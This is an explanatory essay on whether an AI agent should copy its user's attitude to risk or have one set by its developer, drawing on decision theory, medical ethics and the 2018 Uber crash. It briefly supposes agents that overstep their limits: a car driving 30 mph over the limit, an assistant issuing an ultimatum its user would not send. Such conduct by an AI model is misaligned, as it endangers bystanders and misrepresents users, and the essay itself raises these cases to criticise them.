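# Whose Attitude to Risk Should an AI Agent Adopt? The Proxy Model and the Off-the-Shelf Tool Model

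## Risk attitudes and the two models of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system able and permitted to carry out complex actions with little supervision, such as booking a table, buying a plane ticket or moving savings between funds. These actions can go wrong, so the agent needs an attitude to risk, which is a way of weighing the chance of a bad result against the chance of a good one. People's attitudes to risk differ a good deal. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whose attitude an agent should adopt when it acts for somebody else, and they describe two answers. Under the proxy model, the agent copies its user's attitude. Under the off-the-shelf tool model (or tool model), the agent's developer fixes the attitude or keeps it within tight limits.

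The paper opens with an example of two diners, Nate and Kate, who are choosing between Restaurant A, which is new and fashionable but takes no reservations, and Restaurant B, which is mediocre but can be booked. Both like A more than twice as much as B, and both put their chance of getting into A at about 50%. Nate tries A, while Kate books B. They agree about what each dinner is worth and how likely it is, but they choose differently because their risk attitudes differ, meaning how much weight each gives to possible bad outcomes relative to good ones, beyond the probabilities and values of those outcomes.

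Some numbers help here. Say that dinner at A is worth 10 to both of them, failing to get in is worth 0, and dinner at B is worth 4. These are utilities, measures of how much a person values an outcome. The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

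EU = p(o₁)·u(o₁) + p(o₂)·u(o₂) + … + p(oₙ)·u(oₙ)

Here o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes, p gives each outcome's probability and u gives its utility. Restaurant A scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and B scores 4. Nate is risk-neutral, meaning he considers only the average, so he picks A. By this rule, Kate is making a mistake.

Expected utility is an average, so it doesn't reflect how far apart the possible outcomes are. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two coin flips. The first gains 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails, while the second gains 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same bet.

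The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, defends a more general rule, risk-weighted expected utility, on which Kate's choice can be as rational as Nate's. For a gamble with two outcomes, start with the value of the worse one, which the person gets at the very least. Then add the improvement that the better outcome would bring, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected utility that weight is simply the probability of the improvement. Buchak puts a function of the probability, r, in its place:

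REU = u(x₁) + r(p)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

where x₁ is the worse outcome, x₂ the better one and p the probability of the better one. She calls r the risk function. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. Her working example is r(p) = p². If that is Kate's risk function, a 50% chance gets a weight of only 0.25, and restaurant A scores 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Restaurant B is certain and keeps its 4, so Kate takes B. She would need a chance of a little over 63% of getting a table before A became worth the trouble. Nate would go at anything above 40%.

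With more than two outcomes the same procedure climbs from the worst to the best, one step at a time:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. One of Buchak's gambles pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. For someone who values dollars in proportion to their number, its expected utility is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2. With squared weights it comes to 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2, or 1.375.

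Squaring produces caution because it shrinks every probability short of certainty. Any power above 1 does the same, while a power below 1 inflates the probabilities and produces risk-seeking. (One sentence in the appendix to Clatterbuck and colleagues' report reverses this, but the worked example beside it, which uses squaring, is correct.) In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a risk-avoidant person has a convex risk function, a risk-inclined person has a concave one, and someone like Nate has a straight line. With these utilities, any power above about 1.32 is enough for Kate to choose B.

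Many economists would instead treat Kate's caution as part of her utilities and say that she values the uncertain dinner less. Clatterbuck and colleagues separate risk attitudes from utilities mainly to distinguish people who make the same choices for different reasons. Their third diner, Tate, doesn't mind risk but dislikes the food at A. An agent that had learned only where Kate and Tate eat would treat them the same, and would choose wrongly for Kate once A started taking reservations.

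An AI model can have a risk attitude that nobody chose for it. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Clatterbuck, reports an experiment in which language models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure payment. The researchers varied the payment to find the point of indifference, which was 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for its GPT-5.6. On their scale, 9.49 counts as risk neutral. If a model values tokens in proportion to their number, which the researchers did not try to establish, then GPT-4.1 gave a 50% chance a weight of about 0.38, low enough to book restaurant B for everyone, while GPT-5.6 would send everyone to A. The newest models tested were mostly close to risk neutral, except Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was more risk-averse and more sensitive to what the choice was about. Mikaelson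 and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may be a poor guide to what an agent does when it has real money to spend.

Clatterbuck and Arvo Muñoz Morán work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and Clinton Castro works at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Their September 2024 report consists of three linked papers. The first is about users and contains the two models. The second is about developers and the legal, moral and reputational consequences they could face when an agent takes a reckless risk. The third is about calibration, which means fitting an agent's risk attitude to data about a particular user.

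OpenAI funded the work through its grant programme *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), which offered between $10,000 and $100,000 per project and included agents' default behaviours among its topics. As a developer, OpenAI has a stake in how much say developers get, which is relevant because Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the tool model. They do so because of developers' responsibility and the difficulty of measuring risk attitudes.

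### Three answers for anyone who chooses for another

Long before AI agents existed, doctors, trustees and next of kin had to decide whose attitude to risk to adopt when choosing for someone else. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma sorts the possible answers into three kinds, and Clatterbuck and colleagues build on her scheme.

Thoma's central case is deliberately simple. The person choosing knows the patient's values and risk attitude and agrees with the patient about the probabilities. One treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. Another has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The average loss under the second treatment is 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would choose it. A patient with Kate's squared risk function would choose the first, because that function makes the gamble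 as bad as a certain loss of 3.42 years.

Suppose the patient is someone like Kate. On the deferential answer, the chooser must use the patient's own risk attitude, or a best guess at it after reasonable efforts to find out, and so picks the certain loss. On the permissive answer, the chooser may use any rational risk attitude, including the chooser's own, and so may pick either treatment. On the required answer, an outside standard sets the risk attitude, regardless of what either person prefers. If the standard is risk neutrality, the patient gets the gamble. If it is the most cautious reasonable attitude, she gets the certain loss, but her own preference plays no part in the choice.

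The permissive answer allows a choice of risk attitudes only if more than one is rational. If maximizing expected utility is the only rational rule, "any rational attitude" means one attitude, and the permissive answer becomes a version of the required one.

Thoma also allows for positions in between, and for different answers in different settings. The requirement to defer may well be stronger when the chooser stands in for someone who would ordinarily decide for herself than when a health ministry makes a funding decision that was never the patient's to make. Booking Kate's dinner looks like a case of standing in, more so than running a pension fund with a million members. Thoma's survey found no agreement on any of the three answers and no conclusive argument for any of them.

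### The proxy model and the tool model

Clatterbuck and colleagues add two questions to get from Thoma's answers to their two models. One is whether the agent is its user's representative or a tool. A representative acts in a person's place, and other people attribute its actions to that person. Lawyers and personal assistants are representatives in this sense, but doctors and travel agents are not. A tool is anything a person uses to bring about a result.

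The other question is whether risk attitudes matter in themselves. Pat and Matt, another pair from the report, hate waiting in airports equally and hate missing flights equally, but Pat arrives three hours early and Matt arrives one hour early. These may just be two strategies for getting the same things, in which case the attitudes matter instrumentally. Or Pat may dislike the risk itself, whether or not she catches the plane, in which case her caution is part of what she values.

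On the proxy model, an AI agent represents its user and should copy the user's risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare such an agent to a public relations representative or the executor of an estate. On the tool model, an agent is a means to good outcomes, and developers should set its risk attitude, or tightly limit it, to achieve them. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to the short list of funds in an American workplace pension, and they reproduce a table of three model portfolios from the brokerage Charles Schwab. From 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one 10.0% a year with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Savers choose among the three, but experts designed them, and none is all stocks or all bonds.

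Each model also includes an account of how to serve a user well. Clatterbuck and colleagues start from a definition by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, under which an AI assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits the user, at the user's request and in the way the user expects. They draw three requirements from this definition: benefit, control and predictability.

| | Proxy model | Tool model |
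|---|---|---|
| What the agent is to the user | A representative | A means to good outcomes |
| Whether risk attitudes matter in themselves | Yes | No, only for the outcomes they bring |
| Which of Thoma's answers follows | Deferential | Permissive or required |
| Calibration to the individual user | Close | Loose or none |
| How the user benefits | The agent does things the way the user would | Best practice, and studies of which strategies work |
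| How the user has control | Through calibration | Through an informed choice among tools with different risk profiles |
| What makes the agent predictable | The user's self-knowledge and a good fit between agent and user | The track record of each tool |

Clatterbuck and colleagues only "suspect" that the choices will cluster in these two columns. Their caution seems right, because the choice in nearly every row could be made independently of the others. Someone might hold that risk attitudes are mere strategies and still want agents to defer to them, out of respect for people's right to run their own affairs. A footnote in the first paper acknowledges that worries about paternalism apply on either view of risk attitudes. A lawyer represents a client while working under professional rules that the client did not help write. A savings app could be closely tailored to how its owner reacts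 to losses, even if nobody would regard it as the owner's representative.

The two models are even harder to distinguish when users can choose from a menu of agents. If Kate looks over three booking agents and takes the most cautious because she is cautious herself, her own attitude to risk still determines the agent's, though only as closely as the options allow. Clatterbuck and colleagues assume in their closing remarks that users of off-the-shelf tools will end up with agents whose risk profiles roughly match their own. In practice, then, much of the difference between the models is in how closely an agent fits its user and who sets the limits. An objection to one entry in a column of the table may therefore not apply to the other entries in that column.

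### Seven degrees of developer control

The second paper replaces the two-way choice with a scale. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe seven arrangements, which they call an incomplete survey, running from the least developer control to the most:

1. Pure deference. The agent tries to predict what its user would do in each situation, and does that. For a user who would put the rent money into lottery tickets, it buys lottery tickets.
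2. Deference with guardrails, which are limits on the risk attitudes an agent may take on, whatever its user wants. A self-driving car picks up its owner's taste for brisk driving but will not go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.
3. Partially calibrated defaults. The agent starts out risk-neutral, say, and moves some of the way towards its user. After Kate has complained about a few wasted evenings, its power goes from 1 to 1.4, and it begins booking B.
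4. Calibration to demographic information. Before Kate has booked anything at all, the agent gives her the risk attitude common among people of her age and income.
5. A menu of agents with fixed attitudes. A developer sells a very cautious travel assistant, a less cautious one and a risk-neutral one. Kate buys the very cautious one and spends more of her life in airports.
6. Fixed attitudes that vary by domain. The developer decides, for all users alike, that the agent will be careful with large investments and relaxed about restaurants. Kate's savings sit in bonds while her agent sends her to queue at A.
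7. One fixed attitude for everyone and everything. If it is risk neutrality, Nate and Kate both queue at A, and both their pensions go into whatever has the highest average return.

The order is only approximate, since a menu is further along the scale than demographic calibration but lets Kate make a decision that calibration makes for her. Pure deference clearly belongs to the proxy model and the last three arrangements to the tool model, but the boundary between the models depends on how tight the limits are. For example, suppose Kate's agent knows her perfectly, but its developer's guardrails allow no power above 1.2. Restaurant A then scores 4.35 against B's 4, so the agent sends Kate to A, along with Nate.

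## The case for adopting the user's risk attitude

Kate has good reason to complain about that last agent, which had perfect information about her and still did something she would never have done. Most arguments for the proxy model are attempts to explain what is wrong with that. Some apply only when an agent acts in its user's name, and others apply to anyone or anything that chooses for someone else.

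### Acting in the user's name

Clatterbuck and colleagues start from the idea that a representative has a special duty to act as the person represented would, because others attribute the representative's actions to that person. Their example is an AI assistant that sends e-mail and arranges meetings for its user, perhaps without telling anyone that it is an AI. If it takes much larger or smaller risks than the user would, it gives the people it writes to a false impression of the user.

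Suppose a client offers Kate a contract worth 6 to her. Her assistant can accept, or it can reply with a final demand worth 10, which has a 70% chance of success and otherwise loses her the contract. A risk-neutral assistant sends the demand, because 0.7 × 10 is 7. Kate, with her squared risk function, would value the demand at only 0.7² × 10, or 4.9, and accept the offer. If the assistant sends the demand, the client will believe that Kate issues ultimatums, even if he gives in.

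Users may also be more willing to take responsibility for an agent that acts as they would. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect a user to take some credit when an assistant arranges a successful dinner, but to disown an e-mail full of out-of-character insults. They think an action far riskier or more timid than the user can identify with could alienate the user in the same way. Thoma adds an argument from fairness in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. Users decide to switch an agent on, often have to supervise it, and may have to live with the memory of an accident. It seems unfair to blame them for choices they had no say in and would not have endorsed. She notes that German law already makes individual users liable for damage caused by parking-distance systems. The argument is much weaker where the manufacturer is liable instead.

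Greater trust is a less certain benefit. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a cautious person may not trust an agent that takes big risks, and that a bold person will find a timid one frustrating. This is a prediction, and they leave the effect of risk attitudes on trust as a question for future research. They also say that trust depends on evidence of competence, such as how many flights an agent's users have missed. An agent fitted to one person has much less of this evidence.

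### The pension gamble

Few people would mistake a savings-management program for its owner, so faithfulness is a weak reason for it to copy the owner's caution. A different argument is that people care about how others take risks for them, not only about the outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client who discovers that her financial adviser risked all her retirement savings on a bet. The bet paid off, leaving her with slightly more money than safer investments would have. Has she lost anything she values?

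She has lost something if she objects to the risk itself, but not if her caution was only a strategy for having enough money in old age. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that seeing caution as an objection to risk itself supports deference, while seeing it as a strategy fits better with the permissive or required answer.

The case is a poor test of the two views, because a client could be furious about the secrecy whatever she thinks about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues try to set the secrecy aside by asking whether she has lost something, a narrower question than whether the adviser wronged her. But their second paper allows that, even on the strategy view, an agent can harm a user by exposing her to an unreasonable chance of loss, and staking a whole pension surely does that. Thoma's example of two medical treatments is a fairer test, since a sensible person could choose either. In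 *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, she imagines that the doctor chooses the gamble for a patient who would have taken the certain loss, and that the patient is lucky. The two views give the same answers as before, but it is much less obvious that the patient has a complaint.

It also matters what a person dislikes about risk. If Pat, who gets to the airport three hours early, dislikes only the anxiety, an agent could spare her that by leaving little time before the flight and not telling her, but this would not be deference. The argument works only if she objects to the chance of missing the plane whether or not she knows about it. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley understand risk attitudes this way, as desires about chances that are no different in kind from desires about outcomes. An agent that followed Pat's desires about outcomes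 and ignored her desires about chances would then be leaving out part of what she wants. On this view, if agents should defer to users' values at all, it seems they should also defer to users' risk attitudes.

### Deferring to a strategy

The other half of the claim, that strategies don't call for deference, is weaker. Clatterbuck and colleagues take the strategy view from Buchak, for whom a cautious person may think that securing something fairly good is a better way to get what she wants than making something very good merely possible. But in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) also states a rule that if I know which risks someone is willing to take, I should choose for him as he would choose for himself. So one can hold the strategy view and still favour deference.

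Buchak presents the rule as an observation about how we tend to choose for others. But *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found little relation between what people predicted others would choose and what they chose for them. People may be failing in their duty, but the finding makes it harder to base the rule on common practice.

Thoma doubts that a mere strategy deserves deference. If someone habitually picks the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, a friend who picks the right-hand one for her does not disrespect her. Risk attitudes may be more important than such a habit. They could be part of a person's character or, as Murray and Buchak have argued, something like a resolution about how to weigh good and bad chances. Even so, Thoma points out that a cautious person might be glad to have someone more daring act for her.

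Buchak's later work with Nebel makes deference harder to justify. As Thoma reports it, they hold that when reasonable risk attitudes disagree about two gambles, neither gamble is definitely better for a person, whatever her own attitude is. If they are right, Kate's agent would have to justify booking restaurant B on the grounds that the decision is hers, not that B is better for her.

On the strategy view, deference can no longer be justified by the user's benefit, but she still has a right to run her own affairs, and that may be reason enough to defer to her. A passenger might ask a taxi driver to take the coast road only because she thinks it is quicker. If the driver takes the motorway without asking, he has still overruled her.

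### Paternalism and whose choice it is

Clatterbuck and colleagues use a standard definition of paternalism as interfering with a person's autonomy, without her consent, because one believes it will benefit her. By this definition, a developer is paternalistic if it makes Kate's agent bolder for her own good, but not if it limits her agent to protect itself from lawsuits. Nor is it paternalistic to provide an agent with a fixed attitude to customers who knowingly chose it, because they consented. So the charge of paternalism applies to fewer cases than defenders of the proxy model might hope.

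Thoma adds that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was hers to make. Kate's dinner is clearly her choice, but how close her car may pass to a cyclist is not hers alone to decide.

Thoma finds more promise in an argument from political neutrality. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and governments and technology companies should avoid imposing one answer where individuals can decide for themselves. If so, users should be able to adjust their agents' risk settings. This is more pressing because of the scale involved. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a few companies may end up making decisions that millions of people used to make separately. If every booking agent were risk-neutral, restaurant bookings would no longer reflect attitudes like Kate's, even though nobody had persuaded people like her to change their minds. Agents that copied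 their users' attitudes would preserve the current variety.

### Doctors and patients

Medicine is a useful comparison because Clatterbuck and colleagues don't count doctors as representatives. If doctors should still defer to patients about risk, then representing someone can't be the only reason to defer to them.

*Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* (Makins, 2023) argues that doctors should adopt their patients' attitudes to risk. In its example, a doctor can't tell whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a severe, disabling one. A treatment cures the severe disease but has unpleasant side effects for anyone who takes it. Treating the patient guarantees a middling result, while withholding treatment leads to the best result if the condition is harmless and the worst if it is severe.

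Doctors already accept that how bad a treatment's side effects are depends on the patient's values. Makins gives two reasons for deferring to those values and extends both to risk. The first is respect for the patient's autonomy. A doctor who wants to approximate the patient's own decision needs to know the patient's risk attitude as well as her values, because both affect what she would choose. The second is the patient's good. Her preferences either make up her well-being or are good evidence of it, and Makins sees no reason to treat preferences about risk differently from preferences about outcomes.

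This simple version seems mistaken for patients who disapprove of their own attitude to risk. One patient might always play it safe and wish she didn't, because she misses out on benefits she wants. Another might gamble habitually and think himself foolhardy. Makins therefore says that doctors should defer to the risk attitude that a patient endorses on reflection, which may differ from the one she shows. This also gives him an answer to the strategy view, since people can have desires about which risk attitude to have even if a risk attitude isn't itself a desire.

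The refinement accounts for Thoma's cautious person who would like a bolder agent, since that agent would be following her wishes. It also changes the proxy model, because an agent built to predict what its user would do, which is how Clatterbuck and colleagues define pure deference, would fail both of Makins's patients. A better proxy would sometimes have to act differently from its user, and would need information about how she judges her own habits. Makins leaves open whether doctors should defer to irrational risk attitudes.

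In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis on how policymakers should regulate therapeutic AI, Zhou (2026) also concludes that when a patient's risk attitude is known, deferring to it is the only appropriate response.

The philosopher Luc Bovens disagrees. In a 2015 paper that Thoma discusses, he holds that it is perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even if their own choices would be rational and well informed. His *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others* illustrates the idea with childbirth. Johnson and Rehavi found that mothers who are not doctors have more unplanned caesareans than mothers who are. Bovens suggests that an obstetrician may be willing to take a risk with her own delivery but not to have a death or injury happen on her watch. When the mother is a doctor, the obstetrician acts more like a "fiduciary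 care-taker" and carries out the decision the mother would make.

The data support this explanation poorly. In a footnote, Bovens concedes that the difference disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, which suggests that money is the cause. The moral claim could still be true, but *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* raises a problem for it. If the chooser's own attitude may count, it is unclear why it should count only when it is more cautious than the patient's.

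Bovens's argument also depends on the chooser's sense of responsibility. For an AI agent, the person who feels responsible would presumably be someone at the developer, and Clatterbuck and colleagues cite Bovens when they say that developers' own risk attitudes deserve respect. But Bovens's care-taker closely resembles the agent in the proxy model. His view allows extra caution when the chooser makes the decision, but supports it much less when the chooser is carrying out someone else's decision.

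### Reckless users and frightened passengers

An agent that copies a reckless person will be reckless, and may harm other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues show that copying a cautious person can be dangerous too. In their example, a self-driving car has a passenger who is very risk-averse about being late. The car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time, so it drives at that speed.

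The car's mistake is to apply the passenger's caution only to lateness. A crash is far worse than a missed meeting, so someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would be especially concerned to avoid a crash. A car that applied her attitude to everything she cares about would slow down. This reply fails if the passenger doesn't care about strangers, and the defender of the proxy model then has to rely on Thoma's condition. The passenger may decide which risks to take with her own time, but not with a pedestrian's safety. Limits that protect other people are therefore compatible with deferring to the user about her own affairs.

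### When caution defeats itself

Retirement saving poses a problem even though it involves no bystanders. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a person who takes the safe option in every investment is exceedingly likely to end up with far less than someone who held some riskier assets. She may worry as much about being poor at seventy as about losing money on any one investment. An agent that learns from her ratings will make this worse, because she will reward it for each safe choice.

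A single attitude to risk can produce the conflict between Kate's short-term and long-term caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would be more willing to accept a hundred of them. Suppose each additional dollar is worth the same to Kate. Her squared risk function values one flip at −$312.50, so she refuses it. It values the package of a hundred at about +$7,600, because wins and losses largely cancel out and the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%. An agent that applied her attitude to each flip separately would refuse all hundred and earn nothing, while one that applied it to the whole package would accept and earn $12,500 on average.

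Both agents defer to Kate, so the objection counts against applying her attitude to one small decision at a time. For a pension, the natural unit is all her savings up to retirement. Some people will remain cautious even after considering their savings as a whole, and if they understand what their caution costs them, they have chosen a smaller pension.

### Which preferences, and who sets the limits

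An agent that defers to its user must also decide which of her preferences to follow. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish stated preferences, which the user reports, from revealed preferences, which best explain what she does, and from deep preferences, which would best satisfy her deepest values. If Kate tells her agent she wants to be more adventurous and then keeps booking restaurant B, her stated preferences favour queueing at A, while her revealed preferences favour a table at B. Her deep preferences could favour either.

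Clatterbuck and colleagues leave the choice between stated and revealed preferences open. They suggest that it may depend on the agent's role, since some users want an agent that does better than they do. They set deep preferences aside because these are the hardest to discover. Where deep preferences differ from what users say and do, they say developers should serve them through constraints that the agent does not learn from the user. Kate would find it hard to tell such constraints apart from a developer overruling her. Makins's test, the attitude a person endorses on reflection, leaves more to the user because she can at least be asked. But her answer would still be a stated preference, and people can be wrong about themselves.

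The usual answer to all these objections is to defer to the user's risk attitude unless it is unreasonable, but then somebody has to decide which attitudes to rule out. Buchak separates attitudes that are only coherent from those that are also reasonable. A woman who never drives anywhere for fear of an accident may be consistent, but she gives too much weight to the worst case. Buchak thinks the range of reasonable attitudes is wide and that its limits may be impossible to specify precisely. Clatterbuck and colleagues also decline to give a general rule, because the answer varies with the stakes and the type of decision. They say that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit is reckless, but they are less sure about 15.

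Some limits are clearly too tight. The guardrail that sent Kate to restaurant A capped the power at 1.2. At that power, a person offered a 50% chance of a prize will give up about 13% of the gamble's average value for a sure thing. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people commonly give up 20% to 50%, and Kate, at 50%, is at the top of that range. (These figures come largely from gambles for money, so some of the caution may arise because extra money matters less to people who already have some.) A developer that called Kate unreasonable would be calling many of its customers unreasonable too.

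When an agent's choices could endanger other people, it can follow limits already set by legislators and courts. Often no such authority covers a user's choices about their own dinners and savings, so the developer decides by default. The developer is unlikely to be neutral. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that the law compensates people more readily for losses than for missed gains, which gives a developer more reason to restrain a bold user than to push a timid one.

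## The case for letting developers set the risk attitude

Offering several agents serves users well only if they can tell them apart. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore want a developer that sells several travel assistants, each with its own attitude to risk, to test them on simulated trips or trial users and publish the results. These could include the share of flights that users missed, the average time they spent in airports and how often they overpaid for a ticket. Users would then choose an assistant by its record. American law already requires something similar of pension plans, which have to show savers each fund's returns over one, five and ten years alongside those of a market index.

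Such records are useful because they show trade-offs that people couldn't learn by examining their own feelings about risk. For example, Charles Schwab's moderate portfolio, which falls between its conservative and aggressive ones, would have returned 9.4% a year with a maximum loss of 32.3%. Moving from conservative to moderate adds 1.3 percentage points to the annual return but more than doubles the maximum loss. Moving from moderate to aggressive adds only 0.6 points to the return and raises the maximum loss by another 12 points.

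An agent fitted to one person can't build a record like this. Suppose users of one travel assistant miss 2% of their flights and users of another miss 4%. Someone who flies ten times a year would miss a flight about every five years with the first and every two and a half years with the second, so she might never find out which was better. A developer with records of 10,000 flights on each would see about 200 missed flights with the first and 400 with the second.

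But a record is a guide only to decisions like those it covers. Mikaelson and colleagues offered language models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, and varied the gamble's average value from $10 to $10 million. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average value for certainty at $10 and 24% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 gave up almost nothing at $10 and about 8% at $10 million. A saver who tested an agent with $1,000 and then handed over her pension could find it more cautious than it had been in the test. Developers would need to publish separate records for small and large stakes.

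### Duty of care and shared responsibility

Developers also owe it to their users to test their agents. Since *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the basis of modern negligence law, manufacturers have had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid harm they can foresee. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that developers of AI agents have a moral duty of the same kind. They distinguish a reckless driver, who knows his brakes are bad, from a negligent one, who has never had them checked. A developer that releases an agent without testing how it handles risk resembles the negligent driver. They also ask whether a developer could responsibly sell an investment assistant that puts everything into lottery tickets, even to a customer who wants one.

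Clatterbuck and colleagues follow the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that an AI system and certain people often act together. Responsibility then falls on the people who supervise the system and understand the reasons for what it does. These may include its developer, even when the agent acts later and on a user's instructions.

Their main example is a crash late one night in March 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, who rely largely on a 2022 article by the journalist Lauren Smiley, the car's software detected something 5.6 seconds before impact but could not determine whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

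Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. Its replacement waited one second before braking hard, partly to avoid false alarms. Vasquez says she thought the original system was working. The board named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. She says she was looking at a work channel that Uber had told her to monitor, but Uber says she was supposed to check it only when she wasn't driving. The board's chair also criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who was indicted for negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to a lesser crime.

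With the one-second delay, Uber accepted a higher chance of a collision in return for fewer needless stops, and the driver says she didn't know. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that she had enough support to bear the moral responsibility that came with her legal liability. They warn that developers of agents could create the same situation by asking users to approve a plan at the last second. The case is good evidence that developers should answer for the risk attitudes they build in, but it gives little reason to give them more control, since Uber had nearly all the control and used it badly.

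### Thoma's moral proxy problem

A developer decides in advance how its agents will make a terrible choice every time it comes up, while a human rescue coordinator may face that choice once in a career. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma argues that this difference can change which risk attitude is right.

Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second saves more people on average (1.5), but Thoma thinks it is neither irrational nor immoral to prefer the certain rescue. Now suppose a developer has to set one policy for a hundred such choices, with independent outcomes. The cautious policy saves exactly 100 people. The risk-neutral policy saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts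 its chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5% (it is about 0.04%). She argues that the cautious policy is unreasonable at this scale.

So the right risk attitude depends on whom the agent is acting for, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. An agent that stands in for an individual, such as its user or the coordinator it replaced, should be able to share that person's caution. An agent that stands in for a developer or regulator should be risk-neutral in each choice, because that almost certainly leads to a better total outcome across all the choices. It can't stand in for both, since the individual and the developer or regulator would send the rescue team to different accidents. Thoma adds that developers usually build agents to maximise the average of some measure of success, which gives the agents the developer's attitude to risk without anyone having argued that they should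 have it.

Her argument is a problem for the idea of shared responsibility. If cautious cars cause more deaths in total, blaming the developer for a policy that makes sense only from the user's position seems as unfair as blaming users for risks they would not have endorsed.

The smaller the gamble's average advantage, the more choices a developer needs before the risk-neutral policy can be relied on to do better in total. In a variation of Thoma's example, the team has only a 34% chance of saving the three, for an average of 1.02 lives. Over a hundred calls, the risk-neutral policy would then do worse than the cautious one about 46% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take roughly 14,000 calls. A large car manufacturer may well make that many similar decisions, but a company that sells rescue software may not.

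Users sometimes have their own reasons to want a common policy. If every car drives selfishly, everyone may be worse off than if all cars followed a more considerate setting, so even selfish drivers could agree to that setting. Thoma points out that her rescue case is different because the calls don't affect one another. A common policy doesn't improve the odds on any call, so a cautious coordinator has no reason to accept it.

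The people who might need rescuing have a reason to prefer the risk-neutral policy. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four people at stake has a 25% chance of rescue under the cautious policy and a 37.5% chance under the risk-neutral one. If she cares only about whether she survives, there are just two outcomes, and any sensible attitude to risk favours the higher chance of survival. In cases like this, developers can justify risk neutrality to each person affected without appealing to the total number of people saved. They can't justify it this way when each user faces a gamble of her own.

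### A hundred coin flips

Savings are usually a gamble of this kind. A simple example is a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Its average gain is $125 (Clatterbuck and colleagues mistakenly give $250), and taking a hundred independent flips instead of one cuts the chance of an overall loss from 50% to about 6.7%. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if agents let people make many more such choices, even cautious people may start to behave more like expected utility maximizers.

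The low chance of an overall loss depends on the flips being independent. If a hundred agents all buy the same fund, they have in effect made one large bet, with a 50% chance of losing $75,000 between them. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two bets makes the chance of an overall loss on a hundred about a third, and adding more bets barely reduces it. Copies of one agent are likely to react to the same news in the same way. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as a warning about large numbers of fast, correlated systems.

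It also matters who takes the flips. If a developer takes one flip for each of a hundred users, the group will probably gain, but about fifty people will each lose $750, and the winners won't compensate them. If all hundred users are like Kate, each values her flip at −$312.50, for a total of −$31,250. A developer that adds up the money first instead gets Kate's figure for the whole package, about +$7,600. The developer could remove this difference by pooling the winnings and paying everyone an equal share, but few users of a savings app have agreed to that.

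Thoma's argument is therefore strongest where a developer decides how to spread danger among many people, as with cars and rescue teams, or where one person faces the same kind of choice many times. It is much weaker for a user who makes one large decision and bears the result alone.

### A default for users the developer doesn't know

Even a developer that wants to defer to its users has to give the agent a default attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this problem to choosing a tuberculosis test. One kit wrongly flags 1% of healthy people and misses 10% of sick ones, while another wrongly flags 10% and misses 1%. Which kit is better depends on which mistake is worse. The choice of default likewise depends on whether it is worse for an agent to be too bold for its user or too timid.

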